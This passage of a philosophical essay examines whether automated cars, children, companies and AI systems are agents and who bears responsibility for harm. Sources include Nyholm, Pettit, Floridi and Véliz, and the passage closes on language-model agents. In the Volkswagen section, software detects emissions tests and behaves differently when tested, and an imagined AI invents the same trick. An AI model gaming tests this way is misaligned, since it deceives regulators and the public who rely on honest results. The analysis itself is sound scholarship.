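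These kinds of agency do not form a single scale. Following rules and answering criticism are abilities, but being supervised is not, since a driver gains no ability when an examiner gets into the passenger seat. To be deferential, the driver must give up control when the examiner asks for it, and a car that resisted a person trying to take the steering wheel would not be deferential. Responsible agency does not require a supervisor either. Nyholm says that discussing reasons puts people on a more equal footing than giving orders does. A player must leave the field when the referee sends her off, but colleagues who disagree about a plan owe each other reasons, and neither has to give in.

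It is less clear what following a rule requires. A Go program may search only legal moves, so its goal of winning never conflicts with the rules. An automated car could physically cross a solid white line to save time, but its planning software rejects that route because of the rule. Nyholm's definition seems to cover both, though the car is the better example of rules limiting how a system pursues its goal.

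### A car and a small child

On Nyholm's account, an automated car has basic agency because it uses its sensors and an internal model of its surroundings to reach a destination. It has principled agency because its engineers program it to obey traffic rules. It also has a supervisor, who may be the person inside or the engineers who monitor it and update its software. But it cannot discuss the reasons for its actions or take responsibility for them, so it lacks responsible agency.

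A small child has the same three kinds of agency and lacks the same fourth. She crosses the room to get her toys, follows her parents' rules and stops when they tell her to, but she probably cannot yet argue for or against what she does. Nyholm's full comparison also includes an adult:

| | Automated car | Small child | Adult |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic agency | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Principled agency | Yes | Yes | Yes |
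| Supervised and deferential agency | Yes | Yes | Yes, but can also act without supervision |
| Responsible agency | No | No | Yes |
| Can act independently | No | Yes | Yes |
| Can take part in collaborative agency | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Can be the responsible authority in a collaboration | No | No | Yes |

The child's agency is much less confined to one domain than the car's, since she can also hide, draw, or feed the dog. She also does many of these things on her own initiative. These two differences are independent. Engineers could train the car to mow lawns and deliver parcels, but it would still need someone to tell it which to do.

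### Who answers for a crash?

Nyholm wants to answer a worry about responsibility gaps, cases in which a machine does harm and it is unclear who, if anyone, is responsible. In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) asks whom we should hold responsible if an autonomous weapon does something we would normally call a war crime. As Nyholm reports the argument, the programmers are not responsible because they cannot fully predict or control what the weapon will do. The commanding officer is not responsible because her orders do not fully determine what it does. The weapon acts for reasons of its own, but holding it responsible makes no sense because it cannot suffer from punishment.

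John Danaher has described a related "retribution gap". When someone is harmed, people want to punish somebody, and in these cases they may find nobody who deserves it. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* presents this as an objection to using autonomous robots in war at all. Alexander Hevelke and Julian Nida-Rümelin suggested a tax or compulsory insurance for everyone who uses an automated car, because all users impose the same risk and only luck determines whose car hits someone. That would pay for the damage, but many victims' families would still want someone to blame.

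Nyholm points out that unpredictability does not create a responsibility gap by itself. Someone who chooses to use a dangerous device that runs on a randomising algorithm is responsible for the harm it does, even though she could not have predicted that harm. A gap could arise only if the machine were an agent that acted independently of people, and Nyholm denies that today's cars and military robots act this way.

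His argument depends on who starts an activity. If a child plays with her toys while her parents keep an eye on her, she is acting on her own. If a parent tells her to rake the leaves and watches to see that she does it properly, Nyholm says that parent and child are acting together, even if the child does most of the work. He then reasons as follows:

1. The car does not choose its main goals. The passenger chooses the destination, and designers and lawmakers decide how safely and by what rules the car will drive.
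2. These people also supervise the car, and can stop it, take over or change its software.
3. An agent that pursues another's goal under her supervision is acting together with her.
4. When only one partner in a joint action is capable of responsibility, and she initiates and supervises it, she is responsible for it.
5. So the people who initiate and supervise the car's driving are responsible for it.

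Nyholm accepts that the car is an agent and denies only that it acts alone. This is a milder objection than the claim that a machine with derived goals is not an agent at all.

Nyholm supports the fourth step with the example of a bank robbery. An adult plans it and brings a child, who carries the gun and does most of the work while the adult stands by to give orders. We hold the adult responsible. Nyholm applies the same reasoning to two cases modelled on crashes in 2016. In the first crash, in May, a Tesla in autopilot mode drove into a truck that its sensors had missed, and the man inside the car died. Tesla said that the customer is "always in control and responsible". Nyholm agrees that the human is responsible if she is supervising the car and would take over when necessary. In the other crash, in February, one of Google's test cars hit a bus in California, and Google accepted some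 of the responsibility. Nyholm thinks a car's makers are the main people responsible if they monitor it and keep adjusting how it drives.

A privately owned car that its maker keeps updating is harder, because the owner decides where it goes and the company decides how it gets there. Nyholm doesn't settle this case, but he lists questions to ask:

- Under whose supervision and control is the car driving?
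- Who can start it, take over or at least stop it?
- Whose preferences about driving style does it follow?
- Who is in a better position to observe how it behaves on the road?
- Who understands, at least in broad terms, how it works?

Nyholm adds that ownership and people's roles matter too. For the private car, some answers point to the owner, who can stop the car and see the road ahead, and others to the company, which chose the driving style and understands the software. He gives no rule for weighing them, so his account makes it plausible that somebody is responsible but doesn't always establish who.

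In *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, Schulzke answers Sparrow by locating responsibility for autonomous weapons within the military chain of command. Responsibility is easier to assign in an army because its members' duties are already defined, whereas no such hierarchy connects a car owner to the engineers who wrote the software.

### Partner or instrument?

A critic can grant that the car has supervised agency and still deny that it acts together with anyone. Two friends who walk to the station together differ from two strangers who happen to walk there side by side. Philosophers of joint action mostly agree that the friends share an intention, but they disagree about what that involves. Margaret Gilbert thinks the friends have made a commitment to each other, so either may complain if the other wanders off. A car cannot have such obligations. John Searle thinks each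 friend has an intention of the form "we intend". He regards this kind of intention as a basic biological phenomenon, so his account also excludes the car.

Michael Bratman's account gives Nyholm a better chance, because it builds shared intentions out of ordinary ones. On this account, Anna and Ben share an intention to walk to the station if:

1. Anna intends that they walk there, and so does Ben.
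2. Each intends that they do so because of both these intentions, and by way of plans that fit together.
3. All of this is common knowledge between them.

Suppose a woman tells her car to take her home. She intends to get home by using the car, and the car's goal is to reach her address. The car would take the same route if it carried a parcel instead of her. Neither needs to intend that they drive home together, so the first condition fails. Scott Shapiro has extended Bratman's account to groups in which one member gives orders and the others fit their plans to those orders, but the members must still share an intention. An agent can therefore work under supervision without acting together with its supervisor.

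Nyholm could reply that Bratman asks too much. A three-year-old who helps her father wash the windows seems to be washing them with him, even though she may not grasp common knowledge. But she treats him as a partner. She hands him the sponge, waits while he moves the ladder and complains if he stops. Some cars check whether the driver is paying attention and slow down if the driver does not respond, which is a small step towards treating the driver as a partner. Nothing rules out a machine that goes further, though a car can do its job well without doing so.

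If an automated car is not a partner, we can see it as an agent that people use as an instrument. People already use agents this way when they ride horses or send dogs to find drugs. We expect a dog's trainer to prepare it for the job and warn buyers about the risks, and we expect its handler to keep it away from bystanders. If the dog bites someone because the trainer or handler was careless, whoever was careless is responsible. The same expectations apply to the makers and users of automated cars, though perhaps the makers should meet a stricter standard because they control how the car is built.

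This view explains the bank robbery at least as well as Nyholm's does. Suppose the child thinks that the robbery is a game and the gun is a toy. She and the adult then don't share an intention to rob the bank, but the adult is no less responsible. And when two adults rob a bank together, both are responsible. The adult's responsibility in Nyholm's case comes from using someone who could not answer for what she did. We would also ask Nyholm's questions about the car if it were simply a dangerous tool. The instrument view is therefore better supported, though it reaches much the same verdicts and gives up only the claim that people and machines are collaborating.

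It also deals with unpredictability. A chess program's unpredictable moves can't hurt anyone, but sending out an armed robot with no idea what it will do is reckless. If a car's makers and user have all taken proper care and a small remaining risk leads to a crash, the crash is an accident, as it is when a well-maintained tyre bursts, and we need not call the lack of a culprit a responsibility gap.

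Taking proper care with an instrument involves more work if it is an agent, because the persistence and plasticity that make it an agent also make its behaviour harder to contain. A fence may be enough to contain a randomising machine, whereas a dog that wants to get out will test the fence for gaps. If the dog and the machine each have a five per cent chance of injuring a bystander, it seems equally wrong to use either. One could conclude that agency makes no difference to responsibility, but the comparison assumes that we already know the risk.

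### Agency in arrangements of people and machines

Nyholm and his critic both start with a machine that has capacities of its own and then ask how people relate to it. Other writers reject this starting point because they think agency belongs to people and machines in combination.

Johnson and Verdicchio (2018), in *AI, agency and responsibility*, develop a view of this kind from the Volkswagen emissions scandal. In 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency found that Volkswagen's diesel cars contained software that detected emissions tests. The software switched emissions-reducing equipment on during tests and off on the road, where emissions rose to as much as 40 times the legal limit. On their view, the software had causal agency, meaning that it made a difference to what happened, while the engineers and managers had intentional agency, because they acted on intentions.

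Neither kind of agency explains the fraud alone, so Johnson and Verdicchio introduce triadic agency, which combines the contributions of a user, a designer and an artefact. Here the user is Volkswagen's management, which wanted a car that would both pass the test and perform well, and asked its engineers to build one. The engineers designed the software, allegedly because they could not meet both goals and were afraid to say so. All three contributed to the fraud, but Johnson and Verdicchio hold only the people responsible.

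They then imagine that an advanced AI has replaced the engineers. Management tells it to get the car through the test without adding to the cost, and it comes up with the same trick. Johnson and Verdicchio say that this AI, too, has only causal agency, so we have to ask whether management requested only legal solutions and whether the people who built the AI considered that its users might have legal requirements to meet. They think that we can trace the result back to a person who delegated the task, however many machines were involved in between.

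This is a useful way to investigate a fraud, but it doesn't show that the AI designer lacks agency. Johnson and Verdicchio say that intentions are not computational but admit they have no decisive evidence for this. On a functional account, a system that compares designs by their predicted results and picks one may well have something that plays the role of an intention. They also argue, more practically, that only people should be held responsible because responsibility exists to make people behave better. They could keep that argument even if they accepted that the AI had intentions, as long as blaming it would not improve its behaviour.

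Timaite and Castelle, in *Agents without Agency*, go further and regard agency as a status that people give one another, and sometimes machines, in holding them accountable, rather than as a property of an individual. They draw on 2024 work by the sociologist Fabian Anicker and colleagues, who ask under what conditions people start treating AI systems as agents and call this social licensing. California has licensed automated cars in the legal sense, for limited uses, and has also withdrawn a licence. Timaite and Castelle warn against "agency washing", in which a company avoids liability by blaming the AI agent that it sold.

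The warning is sensible, but licensing is a poor model for agency as a whole. A car whose maker loses its licence can still find its way around roadworks, because its legal status has changed but its ability to pursue goals has not. Regulators also base licensing decisions partly on what the cars can do, and they can misjudge this. Neither would make sense if a car's abilities depended on the regulators' decision.

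Some relational accounts define agency by impact instead. On these accounts, an ultrasound scanner counts as an agent if the doctor relies on its images but not if she ignores the same images, and a die counts as one when someone rolls it to decide what to wear. Impact is worth measuring, particularly when we want to know who or what really made a decision, but something can have an impact without pursuing a goal, as the die does.

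Kropp and Renner (2026) offer a more persuasive example in *Automation, Co-Agency, and Distributed Responsibility*. Their case study, composed from observations in child psychiatry, describes a boy called Noah who learned to wash his hands carefully during the pandemic and later could not stop. His therapists offer him a wristband that measures his heart rate and skin conductance and alerts him when his stress is rising, so that he can use what he has learned in therapy to resist the urge. Noah's washing began as a sensible choice but became automatic, and the wristband, which also runs automatically, is meant to help him choose again.

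Kropp and Renner call this co-agency, and they criticise Johnson and Verdicchio for overlooking how often people behave automatically themselves. They are right that we cannot credit people with all the deliberate action and machines with all the automatic behaviour. Noah and the wristband together may also be able to resist an urge that neither could resist alone. But each can still have capacities of its own. To explain how they succeed, we have to say what the wristband detects and what Noah does when it alerts him. Kropp and Renner themselves note that certain people, and not the AI, authorise its use. So even in a tightly connected network, some members have powers that others lack.

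### Supervision in name only

A person may be appointed to supervise a system and given a stop button, yet be unable to supervise it. Suppose a woman sits behind the wheel of an automated car on a motorway. Nothing has gone wrong for months, and her attention has drifted. If she needs four seconds to notice a problem and take control, the car will travel about 120 metres in that time at 110 kilometres an hour. Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin argue that once accidents are rare enough, it is unfair to expect people to stay alert for them. Relying on automation can also erode the skills a person needs to take over from it.

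Nyholm's definition requires an authority who *can* stop the agent or take control. If the woman cannot do this in time, she is not the car's supervisor under this definition, and the Tesla case no longer gives us a reason to hold her responsible. The engineers may still supervise the car more slowly, by studying its record and updating its software. Nyholm concedes that a real responsibility gap could arise if people lost control of a machine altogether. His conclusion about today's machines therefore depends on how well people supervise them.

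Those four seconds matter less on the instrument view, because people also have to take care when they design, sell and choose an instrument. A company that relies on a bored human to prevent crashes has arguably failed to take care, whatever it writes in the manual about who is in control. The woman may share the blame if she knew the risk and went to sleep anyway.

On Johnson and Verdicchio's analysis, we should ask who delegated the driving and what limits they set. If the woman is an employee whom a taxi firm pays to sit in the car, the firm's managers delegated it, and they remain in the chain of responsibility despite her presence. Timaite and Castelle could add that a company can shift blame onto a powerless employee as easily as onto an AI agent. Licensing could prevent both by making the company accountable from the start.

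Kropp and Renner worry that in a network of therapists, technicians and families, each may assume that somebody else is taking responsibility. They recommend that people keep practising without the device so that they can still overrule it, as pilots practise landing without the autopilot. This is good advice for keeping supervision real, but it leaves open whom to hold responsible after supervision has failed. One proposal for weapons is that someone of high enough rank accept responsibility in advance for whatever the weapons do, even if she could not have intervened. Somebody would then be answerable for the harm, though it is doubtful whether she would deserve punishment for an act she could neither foresee nor prevent.

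If having an impact is what makes something an agent, nominal supervision also shifts agency from the human to the machine. A doctor who signs a program's treatment recommendations without reading them has less influence on her patients' treatment than the program does. She is no less responsible for their treatment, because reading the recommendations was her job.

Without effective supervision, the car still has basic and principled agency within its domain, but it does not gain a small child's ability to start something on her own. If her parents fall asleep, the child will soon find something to do, whereas the car will finish the journey and wait for another destination.

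## Responsibility as a condition of agency

Nyholm counts the automated car and the small child as agents, although neither can be responsible for what it does. Others claim that only a being that can be responsible is an agent, so a car, a toddler or a wolf merely behaves. A much weaker claim is that responsible beings are just one kind of agent, the kind philosophers call moral agents. The stronger claim would leave little room for intermediate agency, unless a being can be partly responsible.

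### Agents that nobody blames

Most writers on the subject make only the weaker claim. Himma says in *Artificial Agency, Consciousness, and the Criteria for Moral Agency* that people and dogs are agents because they perform acts, whereas a tree grows leaves without performing any. He treats accountability for those acts as a separate question. *Moral Agency without Consciousness* (Semler, 2025) treats toddlers as agents who are not yet moral agents because they lack moral concepts. Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025) observe in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency* that a bear that takes food from campers acts with a purpose but deserves no blame for stealing.

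*Moral agency without responsibility?*, by Fritz, Brandt and colleagues, comes closest to the stronger claim. It proposes reserving "agent", and not only "moral agent", for human beings, and calling a computer system a factor, a cause or an actor. Its argument starts from two ways of explaining an event. We say that a woman opened the window to air the room, which mentions her goal, but that the window opened because a gust of wind blew against it. The contrast is sound, but it doesn't separate humans from everything else. If a dog pushes the window open to get at a cat, we also explain this by the dog's goal, even though we don't hold the dog responsible.

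Their main reason is a practical fear, shared by Timaite and Castelle, that calling machines agents will let the people behind them escape blame. That is a good reason to choose words carefully in court or in a company's accident report, but it does not show that only beings capable of responsibility can pursue goals.

There is also reason to think that the stronger claim is false. Before we can blame someone for a deed, we have to establish that she did it, rather than that it merely happened to her. A defender could answer that to be an agent she needs only a general capacity for responsibility, whether or not we blame her this time. But suppose a man with a severe psychosis believes that killers are coming for him and barricades his door with a wardrobe. Himma notes that we do not punish people whose condition prevents them from understanding the moral character of what they do. Yet this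 man is plainly doing something when he barricades the door.

### Resentment, reasons and values

If responsibility marks out one kind of agent, we need to know what that kind can do. In a 1962 essay, the philosopher P. F. Strawson approached this through the feelings people have about how others treat them. If a man treads on a woman's hand, the pain is the same whether he did it by accident or out of contempt, but she will resent him only for the contempt. Her resentment can also lapse in two different ways. She may learn that somebody pushed him, which excuses this act but leaves him a person she could resent for other acts. Or she may learn that he is deeply deranged, and stop seeing him as someone to resent and think instead about how to manage or treat him, which Strawson called taking the objective attitude.

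Many philosophers have since turned the idea into a definition. According to *Responsibility, Reaction, and Value* (2010), a person is responsible for something if it makes her a fitting object of a reactive attitude, such as resentment or gratitude. An attitude can be common or useful without being fitting. People often get angry with printers, for example, though printers aren't responsible for what they do. If a blackmailer threatened to hurt a child unless we resented a printer, we would have an excellent reason to try, but the threat wouldn't make the printer responsible either.

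John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza gave a fuller account in 1998. They look at the mechanism that leads to an action, such as deliberation, habit or a compulsion, and require three things:

- **Recognising reasons.** The mechanism must pick out reasons, including some moral ones, in a pattern that other people can understand.
- **Reacting to reasons.** In at least one possible situation where there is sufficient reason to do otherwise, the mechanism would lead the agent to do otherwise for that reason.
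- **Owning the mechanism.** The agent must have come to see herself as the source of what she does and as a fair target for other people's praise and blame, and must have evidence for seeing herself this way.

Suppose a driver leaves his van in a disabled parking bay. He regards a £60 fine as a reason to move and a £100 fine as a stronger one, and he knows that a woman in a wheelchair needs the bay. So he recognises reasons. He can also react to them, because he would drive off if a police officer appeared. Fischer and Ravizza infer that when he ignores the woman, he is failing to use an ability he has.

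They ask about the mechanism, rather than whether he could have done otherwise, because of a kind of example Frankfurt invented. In one such example, a neurosurgeon has secretly put a device in the driver's brain that would make him stay if he were about to leave. He is never about to leave, so the device does nothing. He could not have moved the van, but he is still to blame, because his own deliberation kept him there.

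Alfred Mele objected that reacting to one possible reason is too little for responsibility. He described a man so afraid of going out that he would miss his daughter's wedding next door, though he would run from the house if it caught fire. It seems harsh to blame him for missing the wedding just because he would flee a fire. Perhaps the ability to react to reasons comes in degrees, and he has very little of it.

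Pettit starts from what we do when we hold someone responsible. For Pettit (2024), an agent is fit to be held responsible for a choice if it is appropriate to urge the best option on her beforehand, and to praise or blame her afterwards. His earlier paper *Responsibility Incorporated* sets three conditions for this:

1. **Value relevance.** She is an autonomous agent and faces a choice in which something good or bad, right or wrong, is at stake.
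2. **Value judgment.** She has the understanding and the evidence to judge how the options compare in value.
3. **Value sensitivity.** She has enough control to choose on the basis of that judgment.

Pettit says in *Minds that speak assume responsibility for what they do* that when we hold someone responsible, we assume that she shares the relevant values, will understand the criticism, and could have acted as those values require. The last two assumptions correspond roughly to recognising reasons and reacting to them. Pettit has no separate condition of ownership, but he does require people to relate to each other in certain ways.

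### The ferry and the safety vote

Pettit applied his conditions to companies, and one of his examples is the *Herald of Free Enterprise*. This ferry capsized in 1987 after leaving the Belgian port of Zeebrugge with its bow doors open, and 193 people died. The man who should have closed the doors was asleep. The captain had no light on the bridge to show whether they were shut, and managers on shore had dismissed requests for one. The official inquiry condemned the company at every level, but a later prosecution for manslaughter failed.

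The company seems to meet Pettit's conditions. Lives depended on whether it fitted the light, its managers could compare the cost with the danger, and it had procedures for acting on what they decided. *Responsibility Incorporated* argues that a company can be fully fit to be held responsible even when its members are not, because they may have excuses that the company lacks.

It is less obvious that the company makes a judgment of its own. Pettit often addresses this doubt with a voting puzzle. Three workers must decide whether to give up a pay rise to buy a safety device, and agree that they should if the danger is serious, the device would work and the loss of pay is bearable.

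| | Serious danger? | Would it work? | Bearable cost? | Give up the rise? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maria | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Tom | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Ruth | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

If the group votes only on the last question, it rejects the device while accepting every reason for buying it. To defend its decisions, it has to follow its majority judgments on the first three questions and give up the rise, even though no member favours doing so. So the group can reach a judgment that none of its members shares, and if the decision turns out badly, each member can truthfully say they opposed it.

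One can accept all this and still doubt that blaming companies achieves anything that regulating them and blaming their managers would not. Pettit replies that if only individuals could be blamed, people would have an incentive to organise companies so that nobody inside is ever to blame.

### From companies to machines

In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, List (2021) points out that companies and AI systems are both non-human, goal-directed agents that affect society. He tentatively concludes that some AI systems might one day qualify as responsible moral agents, as companies do.

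Suppose a child runs in front of one of today's automated cars, which must either brake so hard that it may injure its passenger or swerve towards a cyclist. Something of value is at stake, and the car's software ranks the options, perhaps by assigning a penalty to each. But this ranking does not amount to a judgment that hitting the cyclist would be bad. If an engineer had entered the penalty for hitting a cyclist with the wrong sign, the car would steer for cyclists, and nothing in it would count against doing so. The car therefore fails Pettit's condition of value judgment and has no such judgment on which to base its choices.

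*Moral zombies* (Véliz, 2021) draws a similar distinction between reasons and instructions. A robot may offer to carry a man's shopping whenever it detects that he is struggling, but his struggling is not a reason for the robot. Engineers could have programmed it to detect something else. Véliz adds that nobody can persuade an algorithm with good reasons. Some programs now accept arguments in ordinary language, so the claim must be checked for each system, but it holds for the car.

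A company can draw on its members' understanding. If a widow tells the ferry company what it has done to her, its directors know what she means and can change its procedures in response. The car has no members whose understanding it could use. *Intelligent Machines, Collectives, and Moral Responsibility* (2024) uses this difference in an argument about ownership. It compares machines to secretly manipulated people, because designers determine the machines' choices in advance, and treats groups as an exception because they consist of persons. It also allows that designers might one day specify a machine so abstractly that we could hold it responsible.

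Räz thought a machine could come to own its mechanism by learning, but he meant agency in a thin sense. AlphaGo Zero may own its mechanism in that sense, but Fischer and Ravizza's condition requires an agent to regard itself as a fair target for criticism, which AlphaGo Zero does not do.

List also proposes that, in the meantime, regulators allow autonomous AI in high-stakes settings only if its makers have designed it to be moral or someone has agreed to take on liability for it. *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability* objects that designing moral AI is too hard to demand, and that there are other ways to check a system's quality. It also holds that an agreement can fill a gap in responsibility only if we already have independent grounds for holding the group that signs it responsible. This last point has some merit, because a carmaker can agree to pay for whatever its cars do,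 but it can't make itself blameworthy by signing a contract.

### Can someone be partly responsible?

Pettit's conditions allow for partial responsibility. If a person cannot judge the value of her options at all, or cannot act on her judgment, we exempt her from blame. If she can do both but less well than usual, she has an excuse that reduces the blame. Mele's fearful man could be partly responsible in this way.

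David Shoemaker has argued that responsibility can also be partial because it has three parts, which some people have only in part:

- **Attributability.** An action or attitude expresses what a person cares about or is committed to, so we can admire or despise her for it.
- **Answerability.** It rests on her assessment of reasons, so we can ask why she did this and not something else.
- **Accountability.** She can appreciate the claims that other people make on her, so we can be angry with her for ignoring them.

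A mother may still love her grown son after he has murdered someone, even though she thinks she has every reason to stop. Her love is attributable to her, since it is among the clearest signs of what she cares about. But it would be a mistake to demand her reasons for it, because it isn't based on any. By contrast, a psychopath who cheats his business partner can explain exactly why he did it, but if he is unable to see his partner's ruin as a reason against it, Shoemaker would say that he is not accountable for it.

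Shoemaker's division describes children better than simply saying they are not responsible agents. A four-year-old's kindness to her baby sister is already her own. When her father asks why she hit her brother, she can give a reason, though a poor one, such as "he took my train." Her father's anger is partly real and partly performed for her benefit. Strawson likewise described parents as moving gradually from managing a child to treating her as someone they can resent.

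Pettit thinks that treating people as if they were already responsible can help to make them so. Parents who doubt a fifteen-year-old's judgment may still leave her in charge of the house for a weekend and hold her responsible for its state, because this helps her to become responsible. He extends the idea to groups. If outsiders blame a loosely organised movement for what its supporters do, its members may set up procedures that allow it to answer for those actions.

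Training a machine by reward is a little like praising and blaming a child, but the child learns from the reason as well as from the scolding. Suppose her father tells her not to take bricks from her brother's tower because he is still building it. If she later leaves his half-finished drawing alone, she has understood the reason. Training that only penalises touching the bricks gives a system no reason to leave the drawing alone. Engineers who retrain a car's software after a crash are not holding the car responsible, any more than a mechanic is when she adjusts its brakes.

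### Answerable in one domain

A Go program can be an agent on the board and nowhere else, and in a limited sense a machine can also be answerable in only one domain. If someone asked a Go program why it gave up a group of stones, it could display the sequence of moves it expected if it tried to save them. But moral reasons hardly arise within a game of Go, so there is nothing in the game to blame the program for.

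Suppose, by contrast, that a hospital program decides the order in which patients get scans and can state the symptoms behind every decision. A nurse objects that the man in ninth place missed his turn because he is deaf and didn't hear his name. A porter reports that the woman in second place is there because her brother bribed a clerk to change her record. Neither objection is about symptoms, so the program would have to understand deafness, bribery and fairness to answer them. Although its task is only to order a list, the reasons relevant to that task can come from any subject.

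So we should distinguish the range of things a system can do from the range of reasons it can take into account. To be answerable for decisions that affect people, a system must be able to consider a wide range of reasons, but it doesn't need to be able to do many things. A person with locked-in syndrome can do very little but is still fully answerable. Véliz makes the related point that a chess program with no other skills could shut itself off in protest if it were morally opposed to playing chess.

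Semler gives another reason to expect breadth. Having a concept plausibly involves being able to combine it freely with others. Anyone who can think that dogs are cute and cats are scary can also think that cats are cute. If the hospital program could apply "unfair" to queues but not to bribes, we would doubt that it had the concept of unfairness. Formosa and colleagues likewise suggest that a system could be a moral agent, in a limited sense, only if it could handle a varied range of new cases. That makes moral agency a matter of degree, depending on how many kinds of reason a system can respond to, and most machines' domains are too narrow for it.

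### Accountable without being responsible

Floridi and Sanders (2004), in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, avoid these demands by separating moral agency from responsibility altogether. They judge a system at a level of abstraction, which is a choice of which features to observe. At a given level, a system is an agent if it has:

- **interactivity**, which means that it responds to a stimulus by changing its state
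- **autonomy**, which means that it can also change its state without a stimulus
- **adaptability**, which means that it can change the rules by which its state changes.

An agent is a moral agent if its actions can do good or evil. For software, Floridi and Sanders suggest setting a threshold on what we observe. An agent is good if all its actions respect the threshold and evil if any of them violates it. For instance, we could observe a delivery robot's distance from the nearest pedestrian and set the threshold at half a metre. Readings of 2.1, 0.9 and 0.6 metres would make the robot good, but a single reading of 0.4 would make it evil. The rule is easy to apply, but few human beings would count as good under it.

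Fritz and colleagues apply the account to a program that Amazon developed to rate job applicants, which marked down CVs containing the word "women's". If we observe only the CVs going in and the ratings coming out, the program seems to have all three features. If we also observe its learning algorithm, we may see only a fixed procedure for turning data into ratings, so the program no longer seems adaptable. The answer depends on what we choose to observe, as it does with Abel and colleagues' frames.

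On the first description, the program is a moral agent because its ratings harm women. Floridi and Sanders would call it accountable, since it is the source of the harm, but not responsible, since responsibility requires the right intentional states. Their sense of "accountable" is far less demanding than Shoemaker's. The appropriate response is to modify the program, disconnect it or delete it.

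Fritz and colleagues reply that avalanches, chainsaws and rabid dogs also cause suffering, and no one calls them moral agents. This is too quick, because an avalanche cannot change its own rules and so is not an agent on this account, while Floridi and Sanders are happy to include animals. Another of their objections is better. They list eight candidates for responsibility when such a program does harm:

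- the program itself
- its users
- their managers
- the organisation
- the data scientists
- the people whose past decisions supplied the training data
- the software engineers
- the developers of the underlying algorithm.

Calling the program accountable does not help us choose among the other seven, and it may give them an excuse. Engineers can also delete a program without first calling it a moral agent.

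Véliz thinks it makes no sense to identify something as a moral agent without evaluating it as responsible. The dispute is partly about words, because Floridi and Sanders define their terms. But modifying, disconnecting and deleting are ways of managing a thing, and they belong to what Strawson called the objective attitude. A machine that is accountable in this sense does not have even a small share of the responsibility that people have.

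### Does responsibility require feeling?

Himma thinks a moral agent must be able to choose its acts freely and to know right from wrong. He divides the second capacity into having moral concepts, grasping basic principles, seeing which facts make a principle relevant, and applying it correctly in clear cases. He argues that all of this presupposes consciousness, although he doesn't mention consciousness in describing these capacities. He says praise and punishment are rational responses only to beings that can have feelings such as pride and shame.

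That may be true of punishment but not of responsibility. Semler accepts that praising an unconscious being to make it happy is pointless, but holds that it could still deserve the praise. Companies are also a difficult case for Himma, because nobody thinks the ferry company itself felt shame, though he could answer that its directors did.

Véliz develops the most detailed argument for requiring feeling. She imagines a moral zombie, which acts just as a person would but has no experiences. Suppose it steps off a woman's foot when she says that it hurts. Véliz doubts that it responded to the woman's reason, because it has never felt pain and so cannot understand her complaint. On her view, a being that feels nothing values nothing, so it cannot act for a moral reason and can only follow proxies for morality. For example, a program that tries not to make people cry will go wrong when a child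 needs a vaccination, and programmers cannot list every such exception beforehand.

Semler replies that the zombie can know nearly everything that matters about pain, including what causes it, how it affects people and that they want it to stop. We use the same kind of knowledge when we think about someone else's pain. Nobody knows what an octopus's suffering feels like, but many people understand why it is wrong to cause it. If the zombie believes that it is hurting the woman and wants her not to be hurt, it steps off her foot for the right reason. Semler thinks the zombie can want this, because many human desires involve no feeling. A teacher can want a marker to write on the board without feeling anything about markers.

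Semler's example of the marker is weaker than the rest of her case, because the teacher wants the marker for the sake of something else, and Véliz would ask whether any of the teacher's desires would matter to her if she had never felt anything. Semler admits that her examples mostly involve people who are already conscious, and that no existing being understands morality without being conscious. The example of psychopaths doesn't settle the matter either. Véliz takes them to show that high intelligence without moral emotion is not enough for moral agency. Semler answers that they may be moral agents who behave badly, or that they may lack moral agency because they govern themselves badly in other ways. But Véliz's worry about proxies applies only to a machine that works from a list of rules, not to the zombie, which by definition handles cases like vaccination as well as we do.

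We don't have to decide between them for the standard cases, because a Go program or an automated car would lack moral agency even if it were conscious. It cannot recognise moral reasons as reasons. Semler says the same of cash machines and simple chatbots, and leaves open whether companies are moral agents.

The dispute matters for machines that might be built later. James Moor distinguished four levels of ethical agent, which Formosa and colleagues illustrate with toasters. An ethical impact agent merely affects people, like a toaster that burns someone's hand. An implicit ethical agent has a built-in safeguard, such as a warning light. An explicit ethical agent would turn the light on because it had worked out that it ought to warn people, and a full ethical agent would also have consciousness, intentionality and free will. Véliz holds that nothing could be an explicit ethical agent without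 being a full one, but Formosa and colleagues think something might. They have in mind a system that combines built-in principles with learning from cases, weighs conflicting considerations, and copes with a wide range of new situations. Such a system might have limited moral agency without being conscious.

Formosa and colleagues put this forward cautiously, and it fits badly with another part of their paper. They deny that present AI systems have even the basic agency of a bacterium, because programmers fixed those systems' objectives in advance. But engineers would also choose the imagined system's principles and training. If a machine cannot be an agent when its goals come from its designers, then this system should not count as one either, however well it reasons about right and wrong. If it can, Formosa and colleagues need another reason to deny that a Go program is an agent.

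## Agents built on language models

A language model calculates how likely each possible token (a word or part of a word) is to come next in a text. A computer picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Repeating this process is enough to hold a conversation but not to open a file or send an email, and it stops when the answer ends. A coding agent uses the same kind of model but can work on a request for hours.

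### From predicting text to doing things

The difference comes from an ordinary program that runs around the model. Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models*, call this program the harness, and define an agentic language model as a language model plus a harness. Suppose a user asks a coding agent to find out why a booking website shows the wrong dates:

1. The harness puts together a text that contains general instructions, the user's request and a list of tools, which are commands the harness can carry out.
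2. The model continues the text with a command to run the website's tests.
3. The harness runs them and adds the result to the text. One test failed because the site read 3/4 as 4 March instead of 3 April.
4. The model continues the longer text with a correction to the code. The harness makes the change and runs the tests again.
5. The cycle repeats until the model writes that the work is finished, or the harness reaches a limit on time or cost.

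A long task produces more text than the model can take in at once. *Agent Identity Evals* (2025) describes the usual remedy, in which the harness condenses earlier output and retrieves notes from an external database.

The loop supplies the feedback that Rosenblueth and colleagues required, because the difference between the actual and desired test results controls what happens next. A chatbot without tools gets such feedback only if its user types it.

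### Which part is the agent?

Suppose a company runs this coding agent for a thousand customers at once. It is deleting old bookings for one customer and restoring them for another. If the agent were the model itself, it would have a thousand goals, many in conflict.

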